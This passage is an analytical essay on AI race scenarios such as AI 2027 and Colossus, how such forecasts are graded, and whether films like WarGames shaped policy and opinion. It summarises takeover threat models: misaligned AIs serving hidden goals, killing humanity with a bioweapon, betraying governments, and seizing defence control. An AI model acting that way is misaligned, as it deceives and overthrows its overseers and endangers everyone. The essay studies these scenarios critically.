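In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4, and the company and then the government hand over more and more decisions because the AI makes better decisions than people do. Robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China agree to end their rivalry by having new chips run only an AI that pursues both countries' goals. But both countries' AIs are *misaligned*, meaning they have goals their makers never intended, and the joint AI serves those goals instead. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

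In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to switch to a safer design. The design works, although nobody has had time to verify that. The two countries reach a similar deal, but this time only the American AI is loyal. China's AI later betrays the Chinese government, which falls in a bloodless coup.

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* resembles *Colossus*. In both, two national machines reach an agreement with each other, and neither government is left with a weapon of its own. Colossus announces the merger and enforces it with missiles, whereas the people in *AI 2027* believe they have negotiated a treaty. Colossus also leaves most people alive, because it is still trying to prevent war. Agent-4 and its successor, which have no such assignment, keep only a few human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything they see on their screens.

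*AI 2027* also deals with a weakness in Jones's plot. Colossus needs people to maintain its warheads, and Forbin's whole plan of resistance relies on this. The machine in *AI 2027* waits about two years after becoming superintelligent, until it has enough robots and power stations to survive without people. Lifland says the machine has no need to hurry because it already controls the situation, but also that the team gave little thought to the exact timing.

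The "slowdown" ending is more like the American superweapon stories that Franklin collected. The American AI works, the rival government collapses, and elections follow. Lifland concedes that very few people might still hold a great deal of power. A Chinese reader would have trouble seeing either ending as happy, since China's AI turns against its makers in both.

Both stories end with a single kind of AI in charge, although this is one of the less certain parts of the forecast. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked how likely it was, Lifland said he had no strong view. He expects much stronger global government, because some future technologies may be too dangerous to leave unregulated, but he can imagine many AIs operating under it. He also pointed out that a machine made to serve two sets of goals might behave much like two machines.

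The AI 2027 team thought the "race" ending more likely. They wrote the other partly to show what success might look like and partly because they feared a single ending would make them seem overconfident. They first tried to write a better outcome, in which people had much longer than a few months to make the AI safe, but couldn't find a version with politics they found realistic. Lifland considers this a useful result. It shows only what four or five people could imagine in 2024 and 2025, so it is weaker evidence than a failed experiment, but they would not have discovered the difficulty if they had written only in general terms about "international cooperation".

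### Marking their own work

Dated predictions can be publicly checked against events. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) did this for the first part of the story. It rated the pace of progress on each numerical prediction, with 1 meaning as fast as in the story. It put the overall pace at about 65 per cent of the story's, and judged most of the descriptive passages to be on schedule.

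The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so a plain average gives 75 per cent and the median is 84. The authors preferred to average by category, which gave the lower, less flattering figure. They also disclosed an error in a graph published with the scenario. AI's ability to complete long programming tasks was advancing at 66 per cent of the pace predicted by the graph's curve, but at 104 per cent of the pace predicted by a central run of the underlying model.

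By the summer, progress looked faster. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent and calculated that, at 75 per cent, an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. The update defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using it for programming. The forecasters' largest error was about public opinion, since a survey they had chosen as a measure showed no increase in how much AI mattered to people. They now wonder whether they chose the wrong survey.

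The geopolitical plot got much less attention. The February review quotes the sentence about OpenBrain's "twin arms races" but comments only on how much AI was helping with research. The summer update covers China mostly in a few unscored notes.

| In *AI 2027* | What the authors found |
|---|---|
| Best AI scores 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
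| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Other American companies are 3–9 months behind the leader | 0–2 months |
| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | "Basically right"; one index suggests about four months |
| China merges its AI projects and gives priority to acquiring computing power in mid-2026 | Apparently has not happened |
| China steals a leading American model in early 2027 | Not yet due |

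The second-to-last row matters most to the race. In the chapter "China Wakes Up", the Chinese leadership commits itself to the contest, and the authors call this part of the story more of a miss. They say they are not experts on China but would probably have heard of such a commitment. They had too little data to grade DeepCent's computing budget. They also judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by then in the story, because the companies' defences could not yet hold off current AI agents. If anything, this makes the later theft easier to believe.

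Measuring pace also makes sense only for things that grow. Revenue can rise at three-quarters of the predicted speed, but a government either steals a model or doesn't, and a committee votes one way or the other. If China never makes AI a wartime priority, the forecast was wrong about what would happen, and moving the date back doesn't correct it. The method does include checking whether events are "roughly on track" before measuring their pace, but that check is a matter of judgement, made by the same people who wrote the story.

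The same update clarified that, from then on, the dates would forecast when AI would reach each milestone if it advanced as fast as technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. This is a reasonable way to forecast technology, but it leaves much of the politics out of the numbers, so accurate numbers should not make anyone more confident about the theft, the vote or the deal.

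### Who read it

Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, say that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including the American vice-president, JD Vance. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. He is its best-documented reader in any government, but this doesn't establish that he believed it or did anything differently afterwards.

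Lifland says the attention far exceeded what he had expected, reaching roughly a level he would have given a one-in-ten chance. The team had hoped that readers who disagreed would write rival scenarios, but few did, and he found those less exciting than he had hoped. Many readers fixated on the year in the title, and some were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast.

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined news sites, forums, videos and blogs, mostly from the first days after publication. Many left out China, DeepCent and the rivalry with the United States, so many early readers in China saw a version without the race, and the technical forecast evidently still made sense.

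### Stories for soldiers

Before 1914 some officers wrote invasion stories to win support for particular tactics. Armed forces and defence institutes now commission stories. In 2015 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *War Stories from the Future*, an anthology edited by August Cole, with a foreword by General Martin Dempsey, then America's most senior military officer. In 2023 the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory published *Stories from Tomorrow*, for which Cole and the strategist P. W. Singer wrote short stories about how new technologies might affect defence. The two had earlier written a novel about a war between the United States and China.

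These collections have a more modest purpose than *AI 2027*. A short story can show an officer what it might be like to rely on a machine's advice when the radio is dead and the advice looks wrong, which technical reports do badly. The officer can learn from the story even if its events are unlikely. But nobody can test a story as a forecast if it gives no dates or probabilities, and the institution that pays for it also chooses which technologies and enemies to include.

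Military authors also use stories to open arguments. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, begins with a fictional war between two superintelligences. In the story, OpenAI announces the first one in late 2026. China gets its own in 2027 through theft and reverse-engineering, and the US government seizes OpenAI's machine. Western governments have adopted a rule that no such machine may harm a human of any nationality. Several years of extraordinary prosperity follow, along with what Zweibelson calls an "AI Cold War".

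The American machine then begs for control of all the country's defences, insisting that only it can stop a Chinese attack. It takes over on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours the Chinese machine concludes that it faces a nearly certain threat and strikes. The two machines destroy each other invisibly, wrecking almost all advanced technology. People are left living as they did in the seventeenth century, and neither country knows which side might have won.

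This is a security dilemma, because the step meant to make America safe sets off the attack. The outcome is the opposite of the one in *AI 2027*, where the two machines make a deal. Dick and Jones had already disagreed in the 1960s about whether rival machines would cooperate, and neither Zweibelson's story nor *AI 2027* settles it. Lifland thinks misaligned machines would probably cooperate, but he reasons that it would depend on how similar their goals were.

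Most people would die in Zweibelson's ending. The world of the seventeenth century supported well under a billion people, and today's population of more than eight billion depends on modern farming, medicine and transport. The rule against harming people would therefore have protected hardly anyone. Zweibelson writes that the machines cannot harm people "directly", but he treats the loss as one of comfort and progress. He also doesn't explain how a fight between programs could ruin nearly all advanced equipment within hours, including machines that are switched off or have never been on a network.

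The vignette vividly introduces what he calls phantasmal war, a conflict beyond human perception. It fits less well with his recommendation that the "Free World" should both win the race and avoid the dangers facing any winner, because in the story America wins by about a year and gains nothing from it.

### What detail does to a forecast

The case for writing a forecast as a detailed story is that the detail makes it easier to challenge. A vague claim such as "AI may increase tension between the great powers" would fit almost any future. *AI 2027* specifies who steals what, when, and how far the theft closes the gap, so anyone who disagrees can point to the step that seems wrong. Lifland says much of the purpose was to be this specific, since people had talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. He also says that a story feels more urgent than an abstract argument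 and that people are more likely to finish it.

The urgency is also what makes the form risky. Each added detail makes a chain of events easier to picture, and often makes it feel likelier, but it can only lower the chance that the whole chain will happen. Suppose a story needs five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

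or about 33 per cent. A reader who finds every step convincing may come away believing a story that is twice as likely to be false as true. A sixth step of the same kind brings it down to 26 per cent. For a five-step story to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 87 per cent.

Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group at a forecasting conference how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would then break off relations. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, presumably because the invasion provided a reason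 for the break.

In *AI 2027*, the five steps might be that China steals a model, that AI research accelerates as fast as the authors say, that the AI develops aims of its own, that the committee votes to continue, and that the two countries' AIs make a deal. An 80 per cent chance looks generous for several of these. The authors know this. Lifland, one of them, says they tried to make the scenario as plausible as they could at that level of detail, and he recalls giving only about 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals they chose for the AI. Multiplying 15 per cent for those goals by 33 per cent for the rest gives the story as written a chance of about 5 per cent.

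But critics can misuse this arithmetic. A machine with some other unwanted goal might be just as likely to take over, so the exact goal shouldn't count against the chance of a takeover. Likewise, without the theft, OpenBrain would have a longer lead and less reason to hurry, but it could still build a machine it failed to control. An estimate of an outcome's probability should multiply only the probabilities of the steps that outcome needs, then add the chances of reaching it by other routes. Disaster could therefore be likely or unlikely even if the plot of *AI 2027* is improbable.

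Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international relations at Georgia Tech, makes a broader attack in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), a piece for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He calls *AI 2027* "speculative science fiction" and says that its curves look scientific but rest on dubious assumptions. The "illusion of precision", he says, suits companies and defence contractors that gain from exaggerating both the promise and the threat. He sees approximately zero chance that a single system will exceed people at every mental task by 2027, 2030 or even 2041. He argues that computers don't care about anything and can't supply the judgement and commitment that war depends on.

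Lindsay is right about the incentives and right to distrust smooth curves. The graph that the authors later had to correct is a small example. But he doesn't say which of the scenario's assumptions are wrong, or by how much, and he is far more confident in his own estimate than they are in theirs. His argument about caring is also weaker than it looks, because a program can break into a computer system without caring about the result, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did in July 2026, several months after he wrote. He is more persuasive about other dangers, such as generals who expect too much of AI and stumble into a long war that it fails to win. That could happen even if he is right about superintelligence, and the stories seldom include it.

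Lifland told AXRP that two other critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, had found real faults in the model behind the dates, and that the team had changed it as a result. He agreed with some of titotal's other technical objections but disagreed with nearly all of titotal's case against making such forecasts at all. His reply partly answers the charge of false precision, since Johnson and titotal could find the faults because the team had published its numbers. But people who read only the story may never have seen the correction.

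Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, makes a related complaint about science fiction in general. He accepts that it can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but says it can't provide valid foresight because writers shape it as drama for a popular audience. Alexander's rewriting of *AI 2027* fits that description, but the scenario's predictions about revenue and test scores don't, because anyone can check them against the results.

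One remedy is to write several stories. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that European officials can ask whether a policy would work in all of them. This is useful even if nobody believes any of the five. But five futures are harder to remember than one, and none of these is likely to hold a vice-president's attention.

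The AI Futures Project presented *AI 2027* as a prediction, but it presents *AI 2040*, published in 2026, as a recommendation. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual authors give this course of events a chance of only 3 to 15 per cent, and that they estimate a 48 per cent chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He objects that a story cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs.

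That objection applies to part of the exercise. Following the treaty year by year can show who would have a reason to cheat and whether inspectors would notice, but not whether the two governments would sign it, because the writers make that decision for them. H. G. Wells had the same problem in *The World Set Free*, where he decided what the rulers would do.

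## Have such stories changed what governments and campaigners did?

Presidents and generals have watched some of these films, and several writers claim that policy changed as a result. Such a claim needs evidence that the people in charge knew the story and then did something they would not otherwise have done. What changed also matters, because a film may lead a government to take up a problem sooner without affecting the solution it chooses.

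### Reagan's question to his general

The best evidence concerns *WarGames*. According to *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of American cyberwar, President Reagan watched the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday he met senior officials and sixteen members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he described the plot in detail, while some of the legislators tried not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?"

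Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. Memos, studies and working groups followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed a confidential order on the security of telecommunications and computers, National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). In the passages Kaplan quotes, the directive describes the new systems as "highly susceptible to interception". It adds that foreign intelligence agencies were already breaking into them "extensively", and that terrorists and criminals could do the same. Kaplan considers this the first time a president or a White House directive discussed what people now call cyberwar.

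In *'WarGames' and cybersecurity's debt to a hollywood hack* (2016), an article for the *New York Times*, Kaplan wrote that the film "directly influenced" American policy on cyberattacks. He drew on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library, so there is little reason to doubt the viewing, the question or the answer. It is harder to know what would have happened without them. Fifteen months passed between the question and the directive, and other events may have contributed. That same summer, the FBI tracked down the 414s, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had got into a computer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Washington would probably have produced some policy on computer security in the 1980s anyway, though perhaps not so soon or at so high a level.

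Vessey could answer so quickly because he asked Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once worked at the NSA. Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that NSA staff essentially wrote the directive, because nobody else knew anything about the subject. They gave their own agency the power to set security standards for every computer in the country, a policy that nothing in *WarGames* suggests. The film's main warning is against giving a computer control of nuclear missiles, but Reagan asked only about the break-in.

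The break-in in *WarGames* also drew on an expert's advice. In 1967 Willis Ware, who headed the computer science department at RAND, warned that once people could reach a computer from unprotected places, anyone with certain skills could get in and roam through the network. The warning annoyed the team building ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which asked its managers not to burden it with a security requirement. In 1980 Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes were writing the film's script and doubted whether a teenager could dial into the air-defence computer. RAND's press office sent them to Ware, who had helped design that computer's software. He told them that the system was closed in principle, but that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a port open. In 1983 the film brought Ware's warning to a president, partly because Lasker happened to live a few blocks from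 RAND.

Members of Congress objected to giving a spy agency authority over civilian computers and rewrote the policy. By Kaplan's account, attention to the issue then lapsed until about 1997, when an NSA team broke into the Defense Department's networks in an exercise, using equipment that anyone could buy. Two real intrusions followed within months, one by two young Californians and one by the Russian government. Senior officials were shocked, and had either forgotten NSDD-145 or never heard of it.

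Reagan also watched many films. He often received prints of new releases to watch at Camp David, according to MEL Magazine's oral history of *WarGames*. Among so many films, one was fairly likely to touch on a real weakness in American defences, and people naturally retell the story of him watching that one.

The case is much weaker for the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Reagan had announced that March. *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018), an article from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, credits the programme to science-fiction writers who advised him, but offers no evidence. Even if these writers persuaded him, they did so as advisers, which doesn't show that a story influenced him. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, claims only that the film *Star Wars* "became associated with" the programme.

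### Biden and the Entity

Forty years later another president, Joe Biden, watched a film about a dangerous computer at Camp David, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, says he watched it one weekend, some time before he signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told the reporters that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. Two days later Fortune (2023) reported that the film's AI, the Entity, had "helped inspire" the order. That goes further than Reed did. His remark is a little muddled, but "plenty more" implies that Biden was already worried.

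Events earlier that year bear him out, because the administration was already working on AI before the Tom Cruise film opened in July. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed, shows him in charge of the administration's AI strategy by the spring and hosting critics of the technology industry at the White House. In June Biden met civil society groups in San Francisco to discuss AI and told them to take as long as they needed. Boak and O'Brien report that Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. Technology companies had made voluntary safety commitments, unions and civil rights groups wanted more, and the European Union was finishing its own rules.

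The order contains little that points to the film. It required leading developers to share safety-test results with the government, whereas the Entity began as a secret government weapon. The order also told agencies to write safety standards and guidance on labelling AI-generated content. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), a summary published three months later, also lists privacy, civil rights, consumers, workers and competition among the order's aims. Biden prioritised labelling because of fake images and sounds. Reed recalled that Biden had seen AI pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The Entity also imitates a voice in the film, which might have strengthened Biden's worry, but Reed didn't make that connection.

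Reed was also presenting a long list of administrative tasks to the press, and an anecdote about a Hollywood film made the list more readable. The film probably added a little to the president's existing worries. Nobody has reported that Biden asked a general about the plot or ordered anything after watching it, so it is unproven that the film affected even the timing of his executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

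### Campaigners who kept the Terminator out of the room

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on weapons that select and attack people without human control. Its name makes it look like a clear example of activists borrowing from Hollywood. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter (2016) examined the connection by interviewing leading campaigners and attending their main events. She pointed out that many scholars had asserted that popular culture affects global policy, but few had investigated whether it does.

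She had already described some of the evidence in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). By 2007, journalists were illustrating reports on military robots with references to *The Terminator*. When the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers, asked disarmament groups to take up the issue, the groups refused because they feared the hype would lead people to dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. The campaign did not start until April 2013. On this account, the films at first delayed the campaign, though small organisations can have other reasons for refusing a new cause, such as a lack of money.

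The campaigners took their arguments from the laws of war. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who co-founded the scientists' network, told reporters in 2008 that he could see no way for an autonomous robot to tell combatants from civilians. Article 36, the first organisation to call for a ban, compared such robots with existing weapons that go off when somebody comes near them. These objections apply even more to a stupid machine than to a clever one, whereas Skynet is dangerous because it understands its situation very well.

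Carpenter attended the United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, where seventeen experts addressed delegates from 87 countries. No campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in the formal debate. It was defenders of autonomous weapons who brought up science fiction, to dismiss the campaign. The roboticist Ronald Arkin accused the coalition of relying on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view instead of "demonizing" the weapons. The films hurt the case for a ban at that meeting, because they made its supporters look excitable.

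Outside the room the campaigners were more relaxed. They wrote "killer robots" in press releases but "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" in papers for governments. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament campaigns, thought it best to mention science fiction at once and then move on to the real world. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said that the first press release had told readers it was not about the Terminator.

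Carpenter's claim that the campaign generally avoided science-fiction comparisons is more accurate for the conference than for the campaign's publicity. The bibliography of her 2016 study lists two 2014 pieces by Wareham, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", on the campaign's website, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Her interviewees also had good reason to deny that a film had inspired them. What Carpenter heard in Geneva is stronger evidence than the interviews because it did not depend on people's accounts of their own motives.

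Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None*, contains more than fifteen references to science fiction. In a passage quoted by ICDS, he wonders whether anyone would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. Young and Carpenter later studied this question among the public in a survey experiment, which they described for Good Authority. Sharkey and Article 36 would still have had their legal objections without the films, but they would probably have had fewer headlines.

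### Officers who argue from films

Senior American officials have made the comparison more openly. In remarks collected by Reynolds, General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking officer in the US military, spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum". He asked how anyone would know what was in the mind of an armed machine, and what adversaries would do with one. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and those machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. Work was describing a security dilemma, in which a rival's machine could put pressure on the Pentagon by being fast, even if it made poor decisions.

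The film gave Selva and Work a short way to describe a problem their department was already working on. The Pentagon had issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, by contrast, told Congress that people who hadn't used AI took it for science fiction, and that the military had to convince them it was real.

Reynolds worries that talk of Terminators makes faster development look like the safe course, because no side wants to be without them. He also thinks it distracts from less dramatic software that sorts intelligence and informs the choice of targets, as the company Palantir says its products do in Ukraine. Both worries are reasonable, but he shows only how officials talked. To show that the talk affected policy, he would need to identify a budget or rule that it changed.

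In *The Code War*, an article in *Small Wars Journal*, the American Air Force officer Emanuel Prodan (2026) uses the same film to argue for cooperation with China. He argues that science fiction predicted the submarine, the atomic bomb and the authoritarian police state, so its warnings about AI deserve consideration. He takes *The Terminator* as a prediction of robots that endanger their own users, and *Alien* as a prediction of technology companies that rival governments. In his view, the United States and China are racing to build something that neither understands or can probably control, and he wants them to agree on regulation while there is time.

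This is a poor way to forecast, because Prodan counts the predictions that came true and leaves out those that didn't, such as the Martian invasion. The atomic bomb is an awkward example too, since Szilard had read Wells before he worked out the chain reaction, so the fiction may have influenced the invention. Prodan has better support from analysts such as Michael O'Hanlon, who argues that every nation has an interest in preventing the abuse of AI. Prodan also makes the good point that governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start but have much less control over AI companies. His argument would be just as strong without the two films.

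Prodan also suggests that an AI could help set the rules and keep other systems in check, which is roughly what the military hopes for in *Terminator 3*. Work and Prodan draw opposite lessons from the same films. Work's is to keep up with a rival and Prodan's is to join it, so the films can hardly explain why someone would choose one policy over the other.

Writers on nuclear command have to deal with comparisons with fiction. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that the United States build an AI system able to order a nuclear response by itself, because new missiles might leave a president too little time to decide. They expected readers to think of *Dr. Strangelove*, *WarGames* and Skynet, and replied that what these films imagined was fast becoming real. But in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people,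 not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

No evidence connects the films to that agreement. Kahn had rejected his doomsday machine before any of the three films existed, and a president has his own reason to refuse such a machine, since it would take over his most important decision. But because of the films, anyone who proposes such a system must explain in the first few paragraphs how it differs from Skynet.

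### Have the films made regulation too strict?

Some opponents of strict AI regulation think films about AI have been too influential. They argue that audiences have spent decades watching machines disobey, malfunction or evolve until they kill people, and that this has given the public a negative view of AI. This makes people readier to accept a pause in development, a legal moratorium or a federal agency that licenses advanced systems. A pause may be hard to lift, they warn, because people tend to prefer the status quo, and licensing may stifle innovation and make a country less competitive. They conclude that policymakers should allow for the influence of science fiction before making decisions.

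The advice is sensible, but the argument lacks a case in which this happened. Biden saw the film and was worried, yet his order contained neither a pause nor a general licensing system. Breton had written thrillers about computers, but he opposed a pause. The disarmament groups want a ban, but they first had to get over their fear of looking like something from a film. All of them gave reasons that do not depend on fiction, such as cloned voices, telephone fraud and the difficulty of telling a soldier from a civilian. Still, people can be mistaken about their own motives, and a film may make a real danger feel more urgent than it is.

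If the preference for existing arrangements makes a pause hard to lift, it also makes an unregulated industry hard to regulate, and the industry is usually established before the rules are. Films can also make people expect too much of AI as well as fear it, and a general who overrates a machine because of a film will want to buy it rather than ban it. Reynolds quotes a warning from Benson, the strategy teacher who complained about Ellison's AM, that science fiction can "create unreasonably lofty expectations" of military technology.

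A fear that a film made popular can still be correct. Ware's warning about networks was as true in *WarGames* as in his paper. Reagan's question was a good response to the film, even if his colleagues found it odd, because he asked somebody who could find out whether it was true.

In these cases, fiction influenced when people took up a problem more than what they did about it. Only *WarGames* has a well-documented effect of that kind on a government, while *The Terminator* seems to have discouraged the disarmament groups before it brought them publicity. The nearest thing to a policy taken from fiction is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 short story. According to ICDS, people regularly discuss them as serious proposals for programming autonomous weapons, though it names no government that has adopted them. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a weapon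 that obeyed it could not be used to injure people.

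## Does watching or reading them change what people believe?

No one can know what Reagan would have done in 1983 without *WarGames*, but researchers can come closer to measuring a film's effect on ordinary viewers. They randomly assign some people to watch a film and others to watch a different one or none, then ask both groups the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the film caused the difference. A survey that compares science fiction fans with other people can't show this, because fans choose what they watch, and the tastes that lead someone to *The Terminator* may also affect what they think of robots.

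No published experiment appears to have tested a full story about superpowers racing to build an AI. Researchers have tested the phrase "killer robots", a film about a friendly robot, and stories of rebellion against cruel governments. One study tested a one-paragraph US-China crisis on 42 people. Any conclusion about how *Colossus* or *AI 2027* affects beliefs is therefore partly guesswork.

### How a story might change a belief

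Psychologists most often explain this effect by absorption, which they call *transportation*. People deeply involved in a story are too busy following it to argue with it. Most viewers of *Colossus* probably don't wonder why the computer has no off switch until they are on their way home, after they have spent the whole film accepting that nobody can turn it off.

The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave (2017) built on this idea in *Synthetic Experiences*. In their theory, people form a mental picture of fictional events, and that picture later affects their judgement much as a memory or a textbook does, even if they don't believe the events happened. Sometimes it displaces factual information. An official who has read a long novel about a third world war has some sense of how one might go, but no real one to compare it with.

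Daniel and Musgrave's main example is Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* (1986), a novel about a non-nuclear war between NATO and the Soviet Union. Reagan read it to prepare for his summit with Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik that year, according to an extract in *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2018). Daniel and Musgrave cite another scholar's view that the book gave Reagan some of his confidence to propose abolishing nuclear weapons at the summit, because it made American conventional forces look strong enough to do without them. Reagan also recommended it to Margaret Thatcher as a guide to Soviet intentions. Senator Dan Quayle cited it as proof that anti-satellite weapons were useful. A congressman who wanted help for American shipping said the novel probably had more impact than all the charts and graphs his side could produce.

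Quayle made the mistake that the theory predicts, since an anti-satellite weapon in a novel works whenever the author wants it to. But he may have already supported the weapon and mentioned a best-seller because his listeners had read it. Before the book came out, Reagan had already said publicly that he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, so his case is difficult too.

*Popular Culture Matters* (2019) contains a discussion of the theory by Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, and a reply by Daniel and Musgrave. Valerie Hudson, who studies foreign policy, readily believes that officials think with the help of fiction. She once watched senior government analysts argue for half an hour about which Marvel superhero best represented the United States. But she doubts that collecting officials' admissions, or tracing their factual errors to novels, can show how much any story matters when everyone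 has absorbed so many contradictory ones. Daniel and Musgrave had themselves written that a single text would probably have only a slight influence in the aggregate.

In their reply, they compare popular culture to dark matter, which is hard to detect but holds galaxies together. The comparison is too generous, because physicists infer dark matter from galaxies that rotate too fast for their visible matter, whereas nobody has measured a set of political beliefs and found that ordinary causes can't fully explain them. The reply's other suggestion, to run experiments that put limits on how large the effects of stories could be, is more useful.

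Forgetting may also help a story to persuade. A viewer may remember the idea that an outsider can dial into a missile computer but forget that it came from *WarGames*. The viewer then loses the reason for discounting the idea, so belief in it can grow without new evidence. The psychologists Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that the persuasive effects of fiction increase over time.

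*Meaning Through Fiction*, a later paper by Appel, Krause and colleagues, cites that study and experiments in which readers used details from stories, including false ones, to answer quiz questions about the real world. Readers used fewer details from stories with fantastic settings than from stories with ordinary ones. If that holds generally, *AI 2027*, which is set in recognisable offices a year or two ahead, should affect readers' beliefs more than Ellison's far stranger story about AM, though nobody has compared the two.

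### Does the phrase "killer robots" frighten people?

Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons have accused campaigners of scaring the public with Hollywood language. Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who interviewed those campaigners, tested the accusation in a poll of 1,000 Americans and described the results in Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics. To test the effect of *framing*, the way an issue is described, she varied the wording of two questions. The first asked about robotic weapons in dry military language for half of the respondents and used "lethal robots" for the other half. The second used "autonomous weapons" for half and "killer robots" for the rest.

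The answers barely differed, and most people opposed the weapons whatever Carpenter called them. One reader of the blog suggested that a comic-book phrase might make the subject seem silly. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to check for both fear and ridicule, and had found little sign of either. Fear and ridicule could also have cancelled each other out.

Carpenter and Kevin Young published a fuller experiment in 2018, which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, including several with killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. Asking about the films first was a form of *priming*, bringing an idea to mind before asking a question. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots"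 changed people's answers.

The label made no significant difference, even after adjustment for other possible influences, and neither did priming in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the film questions came first. Only the most devoted viewers showed this pattern. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

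The link between heavy viewing and opposition is only a correlation, because Young and Carpenter didn't control who had seen *The Terminator*. People who are already uneasy about machines may enjoy films that match their views. The researchers did set the order of the questions, so the extra opposition among fans who answered the film questions first looks like a real effect of being reminded of the films. But this result comes from a small part of the sample, where chance findings are more common, and it suggests only that a reminder can strengthen an opinion that fans already hold.

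A null result from 1,000 people is compatible with a modest effect. With 500 people in each group, the answers to a yes-or-no question would have to differ by about six percentage points before a researcher could confidently rule out chance. The experiment also tested only a two-word label, which cannot absorb people as a story can, so it gives little idea of what a two-hour film might do. And nearly everyone in the sample had presumably heard of the Terminator already. If the films had changed American opinion years earlier, they would have affected both groups, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the change.

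Other ways of describing autonomous weapons do affect opinion. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), a reply to Carpenter, reports that support rises when the question presents the weapons as more necessary. AI race stories rely heavily on the idea that such weapons are necessary. A reader might accept a weapon she dislikes if a story has convinced her that China will have it anyway. But the reply concerns survey questions, so it is a guess that a novel could also raise support.

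### Rebels and cyberattacks

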